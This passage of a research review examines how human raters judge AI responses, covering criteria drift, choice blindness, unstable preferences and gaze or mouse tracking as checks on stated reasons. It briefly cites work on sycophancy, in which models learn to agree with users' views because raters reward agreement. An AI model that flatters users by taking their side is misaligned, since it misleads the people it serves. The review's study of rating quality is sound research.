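Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, found much less drift in people's lists of criteria. In the second of two studies, they observed eight specialists, including an emergency surgeon and a teaching assistant, and encouraged them to think aloud as they used a program called Attune. In Attune, a language model scores a set of documents by comparing them in pairs. The program then derives criteria and scoring rules from the comparisons and shows them to the user. Two researchers coded the transcripts, notes and screen recordings into themes.

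The participants mostly checked a model's scores for documents such as essays, patient records and leases, so the study is only indirect evidence about people who rate a model's writing.

Five of the eight added one or two criteria, and five deleted one to three. After this first look, they rarely went back to the list. In the earlier study, 12 people thought aloud for 25 minutes while using a simpler program that rescored the documents whenever they requested a change by chat. They discovered their criteria gradually, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" So people may settle on criteria sooner if they start with a list that reflects the whole set of documents. One participant who scored essays said that with no rubric, or with one written in advance by someone else, "it is easy to be harsh for the first couple essays".

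Still, this isn't strong evidence that drift had stopped. Participants kept changing how much each criterion counted. One told the program to give less weight to the number of relevant examples and more to persuasive reasoning. This changed the standard without changing the list, much as when EvalGen participants moved from "all" to "most". Several also wanted to change what a criterion meant, but Attune had no good way to do this, so they tried deleting the criterion and re-adding it with a new definition. They might have revised more if it had been easier. A ready-made list may also discourage people from thinking of their own criteria. Shankar and two others from the EvalGen team also worked on Attune, so independent confirmation would have to come from another group.

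### What experts mention without prompting

A list of criteria can also help people notice errors they would otherwise miss. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, tested this with ten scientists recruited at NASA's Langley Research Center. Each scientist chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. A system built on Mixtral, a small open model, answered the questions. In recorded two-hour sessions, the scientists read the answers for the first time and said aloud what was wrong with them. They then reread the answers with a list of questions about particular kinds of error.

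The first part was a think-aloud, but a narrower one than Ericsson and Simon recommended. The researchers were interested in shortcomings, so the scientists may have said less about what they liked.

The inventory came from an earlier stage, in which two scientists and a developer labelled the scientists' written comments on 68 answers. Of the 49 labels, 20 were used by both sides, 15 only by the scientists and 14 only by the developer. For example, one answer about a microphone array left out the main series of tests done before the array went into use. A scientist labelled this an incomplete answer and a mistake in chronology, while the developer labelled it a lack of detail. Researchers who code a transcript from a field they don't know may therefore miss part of what the rater meant, even if they agree well with each other.

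The table shows how many of the ten scientists found each kind of error in the two parts of the session.

| Error in the answer | Found without prompting | Found with the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Gets the main idea right but details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Is too wordy | 8 | 0 |
| Invents numerical data | 1 | 0 |
| Invents page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
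| Invents all or part of a citation | 1 | 8 |

Only one scientist found a false citation without prompting, and that was by chance, because the error was in the scientist's own name. Eight found one with the inventory, although the researchers mention only five in their discussion. These figures count only people who found errors, so some of the others could have checked a few citations, found them correct and said nothing. But most of them found errors after the inventory's prompt about citations, so they probably hadn't looked closely before.

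The scientists always used the inventory second, so they might have found more errors just because they were rereading the answers. But rereading doesn't obviously explain why they found many more false citations and not many more invented numbers. The inventory's specific question about citations probably explains that difference. A group that read the answers twice without the inventory would have shown how much rereading alone contributed.

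The result gives developers a good reason to include citations in a rubric. The ratings would cover an error that experts tend to overlook, but they would no longer show what experts pay attention to unprompted. Similarly, a rubric that asked the two deposit raters whether each response stated the law correctly might get them both to notice the seven-day rule. The developer would have better labels, but would not learn that one of the raters normally ignores such things.

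Thinking aloud also separated complaints that a score would have combined. One scientist asked how diffractive optics, which steer light by diffraction, are made, and the system described their properties and uses instead. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said. "But it's not the question that was asked." Another answer in the same field wrongly explained diffractive optics by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion, and left out diffraction. Both answers might get a 2 out of 5, but the system would have to interpret the question correctly to fix the first and get the physics right to fix the second.

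In *Think Together and Work Better* (2024), Chu, Kim and Yi turned people's spoken thoughts into a checklist for an LLM judge, using a method they named InteractEval. People and language models each described what they would consider when judging a quality such as coherence. A language model then grouped these points and rewrote them as questions, which an LLM judge worked through to score new texts.

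The resulting scores matched human ratings better than scores from the earlier automatic methods Chu, Kim and Yi tried. Points from people were more useful for judging coherence and fluency, while points from models helped more with judging whether a text was consistent with its source and covered what was relevant. A checklist that combined both worked best. This shows that thinking aloud can produce useful criteria, but not that the original raters had used the same ones. A model that "thinks aloud" is also generating text on request, which may have little to do with how it arrives at a score.

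### How far the findings apply to other raters

The people in these studies differ from most of the raters who produce training data. Researchers chose the 39 participants in the four think-aloud studies below for their experience with language models or their knowledge of a field. None of the studies recruited paid crowd raters.

| Study | Participants | What they judged | How researchers captured their reasoning |
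|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 9 people who build products with language models | Entities that a model had picked out of tweets | Think-aloud, then questions |
| Chopra and colleagues, first study | 12 people who had used LLM evaluators at work | A model's scores for documents or products | Think-aloud |
| Chopra and colleagues, second study | 8 specialists | A model's scores, mostly for documents | Think-aloud, then questions |
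| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | 10 scientists | Answers about their own papers | Think-aloud, then an inventory and interview |
| Szymanski and colleagues | 10 experts and 10 lay users | Answers about diet or mathematics | Interviews and written criteria |
| Ashktorab and colleagues | 15 people at one company | Summaries, emails and answers about company policy | Edit logs, surveys and written reflections |

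The EvalGen participants were free to decide what a good answer was, whereas a contractor usually has to follow a guideline that someone else wrote. She can't add a criterion when she finds a new kind of error, but she can start to read "helpful" more strictly or more loosely, and nobody will know unless they ask her. The NASA scientists also differed from contractors because they were judging answers about papers they had written themselves. A contractor who has never seen the papers would have more reason to look up a citation, but might have less time to do it.

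Small studies can show that something happens, but not how often. Even if the nine EvalGen participants had been a random sample of developers, finding drift in five of them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 86%. Small studies can also miss a habit entirely. If one rater in ten read only the first paragraph, there would be a 39% chance that none of nine participants did.

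None of the six studies compared people who thought aloud with people who judged the same outputs in silence. To test whether drift happens without talking, a researcher could have silent raters judge a long batch that repeats a few early items at the end. Some judgments would change anyway, since people are often inconsistent when they repeat a comparison, but drift should change them in a predictable direction. For instance, raters who have spent an hour on answers with false legal deadlines should become harsher towards Response B, while raters who have spent it on padded but accurate answers should not become harsher about the seven-day rule. Both groups could then judge new answers, which would show whether they had become better at spotting errors or had only adapted to the answers they had already seen.

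## Whether the reasons raters give are the real ones

Suppose a researcher asks the first deposit rater why she chose Response A, and she says it was clearer. Her answer directly provides only her *stated reason*, the explanation she gives afterwards. The researcher might also want to know the *thought* that went through her mind as she chose, perhaps "this goes on a bit", or the *cause* of her choice. The cause is whatever would have changed her choice if it had been different, such as B's length. The stated reason, thought and cause can differ even if she answers honestly.

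Researchers need an experiment to find out what caused a rating, and a think-aloud session to record what the rater was thinking while making it. Stated reasons are easier to collect, but a developer who mistakes them for causes may change the wrong feature of the model's outputs. For example, if a rater says they want clearer responses but really wants shorter ones, training the model to write more clearly won't satisfy them.

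### Nisbett and Wilson's argument

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case against trusting stated reasons in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. As Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason. They cited differences in the stockings, and when the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

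Nisbett and Wilson drew on many such experiments for an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Experiments can show what influenced people's choices, and people often name something else or deny the real influence.
2. People who only hear about an experiment tend to guess the same influences as the people who took part.
3. If the participants could observe how they made their choices, they should do better than people who weren't there. They don't, so both groups are probably relying on a general idea of why someone would choose a pair of stockings.
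4. That general idea is sometimes right, so people sometimes give the right reason. But a right answer doesn't show that they observed anything.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows provided some of the evidence for the second premise. They had students judge a job applicant from a file, and varied details such as whether she had good grades or had spilled coffee at her interview. The students then said how much each detail had influenced them. Outsiders who guessed at these influences gave much the same answers, and both groups were mostly wrong. They were right only about what influenced judgments of the applicant's intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that good grades are supposed to be a sign of it. If raters are similar, their reasons should be more accurate when they apply a familiar rule, such as that a false statement makes an answer worse, than when they give an overall impression.

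The third step is the most doubtful. Participants and outsiders could give the same answers on average even if some participants did know what had influenced them, because the usual guess about what influences people is often correct for a typical person. The argument is strongest when both groups are wrong in the same way.

Ericsson and Simon replied that these experiments tested explanations, not reports of thinking. The shoppers had no reason to attend to position, so they had nothing to report about it. Instead of recording what shoppers were thinking as they chose, the researchers asked them why they had chosen, which people can often answer only by adding to what they remember (a Level 3 report). The question was also unusually hard because position showed up as a cause only when the researchers counted the choices of many shoppers, and each shopper knew only their own.

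The shoppers' answers may even have described their thoughts correctly. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people looked at the stockings from left to right and waited until the end to choose. A shopper who did this might have thought that the last pair looked best and been mistaken only about what caused that thought. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks made a similar objection in 2014.

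The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are paying attention to and how they feel about it, but denied that people can observe how one leads to the other. So a rater could be right that she noticed response B's length and disliked it, but wrong that this is why she chose A. Ericsson and Simon's reply doesn't make the explanations in existing datasets more reliable, and even a think-aloud recording won't reveal a cause the rater never notices.

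Developers can check for some of these causes without asking raters. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 comparisons of AI responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The average was −0.003, so a position effect like the one with the stockings is very unlikely there, although raters who favoured the first response could have cancelled out raters who favoured the second.

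### Choice blindness

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues ran the first experiment on choice blindness, which showed that some of the reasons people gave for their choices were false. People looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then gave them the photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. When they didn't notice, they explained why they had preferred a face they had actually rejected. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

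The experiment has an advantage over the one with the stockings because the researchers didn't have to work out what had caused the choice to rule out earrings, since the woman the man chose wore none. It shows that people can invent a reason, but it doesn't show how often they do so when nobody has swapped anything. People are also harder to fool about things they already have opinions on. According to Wu, they noticed between a third and a half of the swaps in a later experiment on moral attitudes.

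Wu tried the method on 50 raters of AI responses, recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each rater compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic. After ten of the comparisons, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and the rater had to explain the choice in writing. On four of those ten pages, the response shown was the one the rater had rejected.

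Raters pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91.0% (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). Of the 50 raters, 39 didn't point out any. One rater chose a response that traced Lucifer's title "the morning star" to the planet Venus. The swapped response said that Lucifer was a planet, and the rater praised it for "specific and accurate information" about the planet's brightness, which the chosen response hadn't mentioned.

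Wu used several language models to sort the 200 explanations by which response they described. The models were not shown which swaps the raters had detected, and a person checked the results.

| What the explanation did | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Described the response the rater had chosen | 69 | 34.5% | Praised details about Columbus's plans that only the chosen response contained |
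| Described the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% | Praised a "clear list of steps" that only the swapped response contained |
| Was too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The table is less alarming than the 91% figure. Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly used the swapped response. Among raters who missed the swap, 62% of the explanations specific enough to match to a response described the one the rater had actually chosen, even though a different one was on the screen. These raters may have written from memory without rereading the page. What they remembered may not have caused their choice, but they were describing the right response. The vague explanations are a separate problem, because "Good response" would fit almost anything and would be of little use to a developer even without a swap.

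Some raters probably noticed swaps without saying so. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the rater explicitly said that this wasn't the response they had chosen, so a complaint about its quality didn't count. About 40% of raters showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine who had never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end. They might have assumed the website had a bug, or they might not have wanted to argue with someone who was paying them. Wu argues that this doesn't matter to a developer, because a rater who notices a swap and says nothing leaves the same record as one who doesn't notice. That's true, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether raters can recognise their own reasons.

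The task also made the swaps easy to miss. The explanation page never showed the two responses side by side, whereas professional rating platforms often keep both on screen. The responses were between 50 and 500 characters long, and a pair could qualify even if little more than a tenth of its characters differed. Many preferences were probably weak, since raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The deposit raters would be much more likely to notice if a page of text replaced the four sentences they had chosen.

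The study is a single-author preprint with a small sample. Its confidence interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats the 200 swaps as independent, although all 18 detections came from 11 people. Correcting for this would widen the interval by perhaps a quarter to a half, but even the wider interval would imply that most swaps go unreported. The study is fairly strong evidence that raters can write a plausible explanation of a choice they didn't make, but weaker evidence about how often they would do so on a real platform.

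Wu also treats choice blindness as a threat to training data. In another experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF before fitting two reward models to them. With a tenth of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed, and the larger model's gap halved at about 33%. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a good deal of damage. But the swaps in the first experiment happened after the raters had chosen, and nobody swaps responses on a real platform, so that experiment calls the raters' explanations into question without showing that any of their choices were wrong.

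### Ratings without a preference

A swap is easier to miss when neither response seems much better than the other. Sometimes the rater may have no preference at all. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions more than once, their answers were often only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no real opinion and were answering because someone had asked. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

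Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings of AI responses are non-attitudes too. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people scored from 1 to 100, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. If the rater had explained each score, all three explanations would probably have sounded sensible.

The researchers looked at 44 cases where a PRISM rater had given an identical exchange two scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, mostly because the exchange was too bland for anyone to have a view about it. Another 14 were *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one rater saw a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, and scored it 87 one time and 54 the other. The same answer can seem balanced or evasive, so a written reason would be useful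 here because it might show which the rater had in mind at the time.

The researchers had picked out the inconsistent cases first, so these figures don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The scores could instead reflect preferences that depended on the alternatives. PRISM's raters often saw several models' replies together, so a greeting might have got a lower score when a friendlier one was next to it.

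Wording also seems to affect ratings. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were on a 100-point scale. When two requests meant the same thing, the same rater's scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Ghafouri and colleagues report that raters who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, though carelessness might explain some of the inconsistency.

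They also concede that many ratings probably rest on stable preferences, especially when one response is clearly better. They worry more about questions of value, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or emotionally supportive. This seems right, and it suggests that stated reasons deserve the most suspicion on such questions and when neither response is clearly better. A rater who rejects B because of the false deadline is likely to do so again next week, probably for the same reason, but someone choosing between two pleasant greetings may pick either one and then give its warmth as the reason.

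Researchers could test whether raters give their real reasons by showing them some items twice and asking for reasons each time. If a rater makes the same choice both times but gives unrelated reasons, at least one of the reasons is probably incomplete or made up.

### What written reasons still offer

A stated reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the choice. If a rater who chose A writes that B gets the deadline wrong, that is evidence about B, and the developer can check it by looking up the deadline. This is one argument for collecting reasons on a large scale, as Wang and colleagues did from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Each rater justified their choices in one or two sentences.

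The researchers counted keywords in these justifications. About half contained words associated with correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and about half contained words associated with clarity. Words about length, such as "concise" or "detailed", appeared in 31.2%. Raters mentioned correctness more often on science and mathematics questions (62.4%) than on general requests (49.4%), as one might expect, since many general requests have no single right answer.

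It's harder to tell how far these were the raters' own reasons, because the guidelines specified what should matter. Overall helpfulness came first, then correctness, then clarity. Length was supposed to affect the choice only when the responses were otherwise tied. Raters also had to open by stating which response was better and by how much. Under these rules, the first deposit rater would have good reason to write that A was more helpful and to leave out that it was short.

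The guidelines may have influenced raters' choices as well as their justifications. Raters of code, for instance, mentioned length and detail more often than other raters. The researchers attribute this to an instruction to check whether the code contained enough explanatory comments. Some of these raters may have looked for comments and chosen accordingly, in which case the reason was real but came from the guidelines. Others may have mentioned comments because they knew they were supposed to, and the keyword counts can't distinguish between the two groups.

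The counts also depend on how much people write. Raters who worked in languages other than English mentioned every quality less often, but they also wrote shorter justifications. In an earlier dataset from the same project, 67.7% of justifications mentioned correctness, but those justifications were more than twice as long, so we can't conclude that the earlier raters cared more about accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also removed much of the disagreement between raters. They kept only the three most similar ratings of each pair, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This may make sense for training a reward model, but it discards many of the cases where reasons would be most informative.

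The question raters are asked also affects the reasons they give. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found, in a handful of examples, that people who ranked two responses explained how the responses differed, while people who scored each response separately mostly said what was good about it. Explanations given with separate scores might therefore leave out why one response scored lower than another.

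*HEART* (2026) compares people's reasons with those of LLM judges. Raters read conversations with someone seeking emotional support, chose the better of two replies, and explained their choice. LLM judges did the same with a rubric. The researchers coded both sets of explanations for themes such as naming a feeling or suggesting a practical next step. When people and judges chose the same reply, their explanations matched on 68% of the themes.

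That number is hard to interpret, because the researchers also counted a match when neither explanation mentioned a theme. If people and judges each mentioned a theme a fifth of the time at random, they would still match in 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of cases. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the human raters saw the rubric. If they did, some overlap in reasons would be unsurprising. Two explanations can also match even if neither gives the real reason for a choice.

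### Causes that raters may not mention

Two papers from 2024 found influences on people's judgements that they might not recognise. Tom Hosking and colleagues, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive AI responses were and found that assertiveness distorted people's impressions of how many factual errors the responses contained. A rater could therefore sincerely say that she chose a response for its accuracy when its confident tone had convinced her. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that agreement with the user's views was one of the better predictors of people's choices in the HH-RLHF dataset.

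There is now much better evidence about agreement. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans about issues such as abortion and gun control, and had each person rate four AI responses. Some responses argued for one side and others presented both. Because each person saw a randomly chosen response on each issue, the researchers could measure how much taking that person's side affected a response's rating.

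Raters approved much more of responses that argued their own political side. On a scale from 0 to 1, conservatives gave an average approval of 0.74 to responses that argued the conservative side and 0.47 to responses that argued the liberal side. Liberals gave 0.75 to the liberal side and 0.48 to the conservative side. Each gap is slightly more than one step on the five-point scale that raters used, such as from "neutral" to "agree". Balanced responses scored 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals.

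Participants also wrote 29,736 comments on what they liked or disliked. The researchers used language models and manual coding to find 25 common reasons for liking a response and 22 for disliking one. Some participants were open about wanting responses to agree with them. One disliked a balanced response about school vouchers because there were "not two sides of this coin". But participants also praised one-sided responses more than the models' ordinary responses for appealing to fairness and individual rights. They may have liked the arguments themselves, or they may have praised the arguments because they liked the conclusion.

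The ratings give some support to the second possibility. Participants rated each response for fairness as well as approval. On average, they found a response that argued only their own side about as fair as one that presented both. So "it was fair" may sometimes mean "it agreed with me", even if the person doesn't realise it. Still, someone who thinks the other side has no good arguments could sincerely consider a one-sided response fair.

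The comments are still useful for finding reasons to test. The experiment could measure the effect of taking sides because the researchers had decided in advance to vary it. Some people commented that they felt dehumanised when a response applied cost-benefit analysis to a moral problem, which the experiment would not have shown. Researchers could now test that complaint by rewriting responses without the cost-benefit analysis. They should also look at comments on middling responses, because the published list of reasons comes only from the 45% of cases in which people rated a response very high or very low.

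### Comparing reasons with what predicts choices

Another approach is to infer what raters seem to want from their choices, then check whether their stated reasons agree. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to infer these preferences without first guessing which features matter. A program learns roughly 32 features on which the responses in a dataset tend to differ, such as whether they use emojis or ask a clarifying question. About four of these apply to a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression then estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, after adjusting for length.

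The effect of assertiveness on raters' choices seems to depend on the dataset. In HH-RLHF, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were chosen 14 percentage points less often. But in PRISM, where many conversations were about contentious topics, responses that asserted definite opinions were chosen 8 points less often.

Movva and colleagues compared such features with the written explanations that Zhang, Milli and colleagues had collected from raters in five countries. For 5,000 pairs of responses, they had a language model check whether the rater's explanation matched any of the four features that set the two responses apart. It did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when they substituted four features that did not apply to the pair. The program that found the features had never seen the explanations, so this is good evidence that raters usually write about real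 differences between the responses.

However, it doesn't show that those differences caused their choices. The test compared explanations with the differences between the responses, not with what made raters choose one over the other, so an invented reason could easily pass. Wu's rater who praised a "clear list of steps" described a real difference between the two responses, but that difference couldn't have led to the original choice. The fact that a third of the explanations matched unrelated features also suggests that many were general enough to fit almost anything, or that the language model's standard for a match was too loose.

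A mismatch doesn't prove that a reason is false, either. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their method represents text in a way that probably doesn't capture correctness. The method could detect that the first deposit rater prefers short answers, but it would probably miss that the second rejects false statements of law, even if he said so every time and was right. The features also predicted choices only moderately well, scoring 0.67 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model scored 0.77.

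Predictors can also mislead, because a feature that correlates with people's choices may not be what they care about. In the five-country data, responses that emphasised sustainability were chosen 34 points less often. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as left-leaning or centrist, so hostility to environmentalism seems an unlikely explanation, though a developer might infer it from the figure alone. When the researchers read the examples, the advice about sustainability mostly seemed irrelevant to what the user had asked. A rater's comment such as "I didn't ask about the environment" would have made this clear straight away.

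A stricter test would compare each rater's reasons with that rater's other choices. A rater who often says she likes short answers should also choose the shorter answer in comparisons she didn't have to explain, and do so more often than raters who never mention length. The data for this may already exist. The five-country dataset records who made each choice, and Movva and colleagues used it to estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, against the general trend. They could check whether those raters are the ones who complain about bullet points. Even if a rater's choices match her stated reason, she might choose short answers because they tend to be better organised. To rule that out, a researcher would have to give her two answers that differ only in length.

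## Reading and gaze records as a check on what raters say

Another way to check a rater's reasons is to record what she looks at, in what order and for how long, which is a form of *process tracing*. If she says that Response A was more accurate but never read as far as the seven-day rule in Response B, that rule can't have been her reason. The record doesn't depend on her memory or honesty, but somebody still has to interpret it.

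### Eye tracking and blurred text

An *eye tracker* uses a camera to estimate where on a screen a person is looking. A reader's eyes rest on a word for a fraction of a second (a *fixation*), then jump to another (a *saccade*), taking in almost nothing during the jump. Researchers can use the fixations to calculate how long a person spent on each word and whether they went back to it. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) calls eye tracking the gold standard for measuring reading times, because people can read naturally and the measurements are precise in space and time.

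Even so, a tracker can record a reader's gaze on the wrong line. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the gaze of 24 people in a laboratory as they read and rated AI responses. When a fixation seemed to land on a different line but further to the right, the researchers assumed that the tracker had drifted and moved the fixation back to the previous line. This is usually sensible, but it would erase a real glance down the page at a striking phrase such as "seven days".

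Eye trackers are expensive and people have to use them in person, so some researchers use a computer mouse instead. *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025) describes Mouse Tracking for Reading, which blurs all the text except a small area around the cursor. People move the mouse to read the rest, and the software logs the cursor's position to calculate how long each word was visible. These measurements correlate strongly with those from eye trackers, and anyone with a browser can take part. But psychologists had mostly used the method with one or two sentences, much less text than a rater has to read.

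### What raters read before they chose

Karin de Langis and colleagues tried the method on longer texts to build PreferRead, the dataset they present in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They recruited 300 people through Prolific, each of whom judged ten pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. Each pair, together with its prompt, averaged 356 words.

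The researchers divided each page into the prompt, the response the rater chose and the response she rejected. They counted a section as re-read if she left it and later came back for at least a second. Raters re-read at least one section in 54% of trials. They went back to the chosen response in 38.4% of trials, the prompt in 26.1% and the rejected response in 25.4%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to the chosen response last. The record would look the same whether they were confirming a decision or still making it.

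Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, but switching back and forth between the two responses, which happened in 17.7% of trials, was more common among raters who disagreed. This may be because people return to a text for different reasons. A rater who has settled on A may re-read it and catch a misreading before submitting, while one who keeps switching between A and B probably can't decide. If she can't decide because the responses are about equally good, other raters will also find the choice hard and will disagree. In that case, the similar quality of the responses causes both the switching and the disagreement.

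The study didn't test this explanation directly. It found that raters re-read similar responses no more often than dissimilar ones, but two responses can be similar overall and still differ in one important fact. Both associations are also weak, with correlations of about 0.06 (estimated from the published test results and roughly 3,000 observations), so a developer couldn't use either habit to decide whether to trust a particular rating.

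Raters also tended to skip the ends of responses, especially responses they rejected. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the rejected response and 15.6 in the chosen one. Some of these would be words like "the", which people barely pause on, but that doesn't explain why the skipped words came near the end. The researchers think raters often recognise the worse response early and stop reading it.

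Skipping was no more common among raters who disagreed, but it may still affect judgments. Two raters who both stop halfway through B will both miss a false rule in its last paragraph, and may well agree. The researchers suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of responses, although these, like a rubric, would also change what raters pay attention to.

The blurring may have encouraged the skipping. Uncovering a page of text with a mouse takes effort, so a rater might give up on B sooner than she would with ordinary text, or choose A partly to avoid the work. In a pilot study, 20 of 68 participants commented on the mouse tracking. Eight liked it, some because it helped them focus, and seven disliked it because it slowed them down. Both the added focus and the slower reading could change how people judge.

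The PreferRead raters agreed with HH-RLHF's original labels 59% of the time, close to the 63% that the dataset's creators reported, so the blurring probably didn't severely impair their judgement. To measure a smaller effect, researchers would need to randomly assign raters to blurred or ordinary text and compare their choices on the same pairs.

### How well looking predicts choices

If reading records contain information about a judgement, a program should be able to predict the judgement from them. Three studies from 2026 tested this without blurring anything.

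In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people each viewed 60 pairs of AI-generated images and chose one image from each pair while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. After each choice, they rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) paid 59 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to ask AI models about topics of their choice. In 695 tasks, people saw two models' answers side by side and said which they preferred. A website logged their mouse position and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking.

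Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, showed people real and AI-generated videos, each twice. Their predictions used the gaze of 50 people who watched videos from five AI models and rated how real the videos looked.

| Study | What the program predicted | Accuracy | Accuracy without the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Which image a person chose | 68% | 50% (guessing) |
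| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Whether the person's confidence was high | 66% | 55% (always giving the commoner answer) |
| Chang and colleagues | Which answer a person preferred | 64% | 55% (from the text alone) |
| Shi and colleagues | Whether viewers on average found an AI video realistic | 71% | 60% (from features of the video) |

The programs did better than guessing, but none could replace asking people what they think. The accuracy figure for image choices leaves out where the person looked last. Adding that raised accuracy to 75%, and the last look alone predicted choices just as well. About a second before people pressed the key, their gaze began to shift towards the image they were about to choose. This shows that a decision was near, but not what the person liked about the image. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't analyse which parts of an image people looked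 at.

Their result on confidence may be more useful. People switched between the images 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times a second when it was high, so they weren't switching more just because they took longer. This supports the idea that the PreferRead raters who went back and forth were unsure. A developer could send those cases to a second rater.

The 64% for conversations is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the cases they later tested their program on. A version that kept every measurement reached 61%. Webcam gaze added little, since a program with only the mouse data and basic facts such as the answers' lengths scored 63%.

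An ordinary cursor is a poor guide to what someone reads in a short answer. In this study, the mouse followed the gaze closely on longer answers, because people had to scroll, but only weakly on short ones. A rater could read all four sentences of Response A without touching the mouse. These participants also paid more attention to the early part of an answer, even though nothing was blurred, so blurring probably wasn't the only reason the PreferRead raters skipped endings.

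With the videos, general measures such as the number and length of fixations predicted no better than chance. Where people looked, and whether they looked at the same places on both viewings, mattered more. When people looked at the same places both times, they tended to find the video less realistic. In one video, a dispenser poured juice into a glass while the level in the dispenser stayed the same. On the first viewing, people mostly watched the stream of juice, and on the second they looked more at the level. The 71% applies to the average opinion of eight or nine viewers, so it doesn't show how well gaze predicts one person's judgement.

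Some reward models use gaze data that doesn't come from raters. Because recording people is expensive, *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) uses another model to predict from the text how long readers would spend on each word. This might improve a reward model, but it can't help explain a disagreement, because the two deposit raters would get the same predicted gaze.

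### What a long look means

One PreferRead rater had to choose between two responses to a request for interesting beef patty flavourings. She spent a long time on the words "the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is it's used as a weapon", then chose the response that contained them. Her reading time doesn't show whether she found the claim funny, was trying to understand it, or recognised it as nonsense and chose that response for some other reason.

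Data cleaning can remove some of the most interesting gaze records. The PreferRead researchers discarded any stop of more than four seconds on a single word because the rater was probably distracted. But a rater might also stop on "seven" for five seconds while trying to remember the law.

The findings seem to conflict on whether people look longer at what they like. In the image study, people spent slightly longer on the image they chose (2.30 seconds against 2.13), but Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that people spent more time per word on rejected responses.

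But that comparison doesn't show that people linger on responses they dislike, because "rejected" meant rejected by the volunteers who originally labelled the dataset. The 24 people whose eyes the researchers tracked agreed with those labels only 58% of the time, so they often preferred the "rejected" response. The wording of the responses may also explain part of the difference. A program the researchers used to predict reading times from the text alone also gave longer times for the rejected responses, though this gap disappeared for the responses that all three readers in a group had judged.

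Looking at something doesn't guarantee that a person can report it, either. In *Graded expression of source memory revealed by analysis of gaze direction*, people saw pictures again after the researchers had moved an object, and they looked more at the changed area even when they said they hadn't noticed a change. In another study, *Gaze direction reveals implicit item and source memory in older adults*, people tended to look towards where they had first seen something, even when they gave the wrong answer about its location. A rater might similarly pause at the seven-day rule because something seemed off and have nothing to say about it afterwards. An analyst shouldn't assume from the pause that she had a reason, or accuse her of hiding one.

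### When the record and the report disagree

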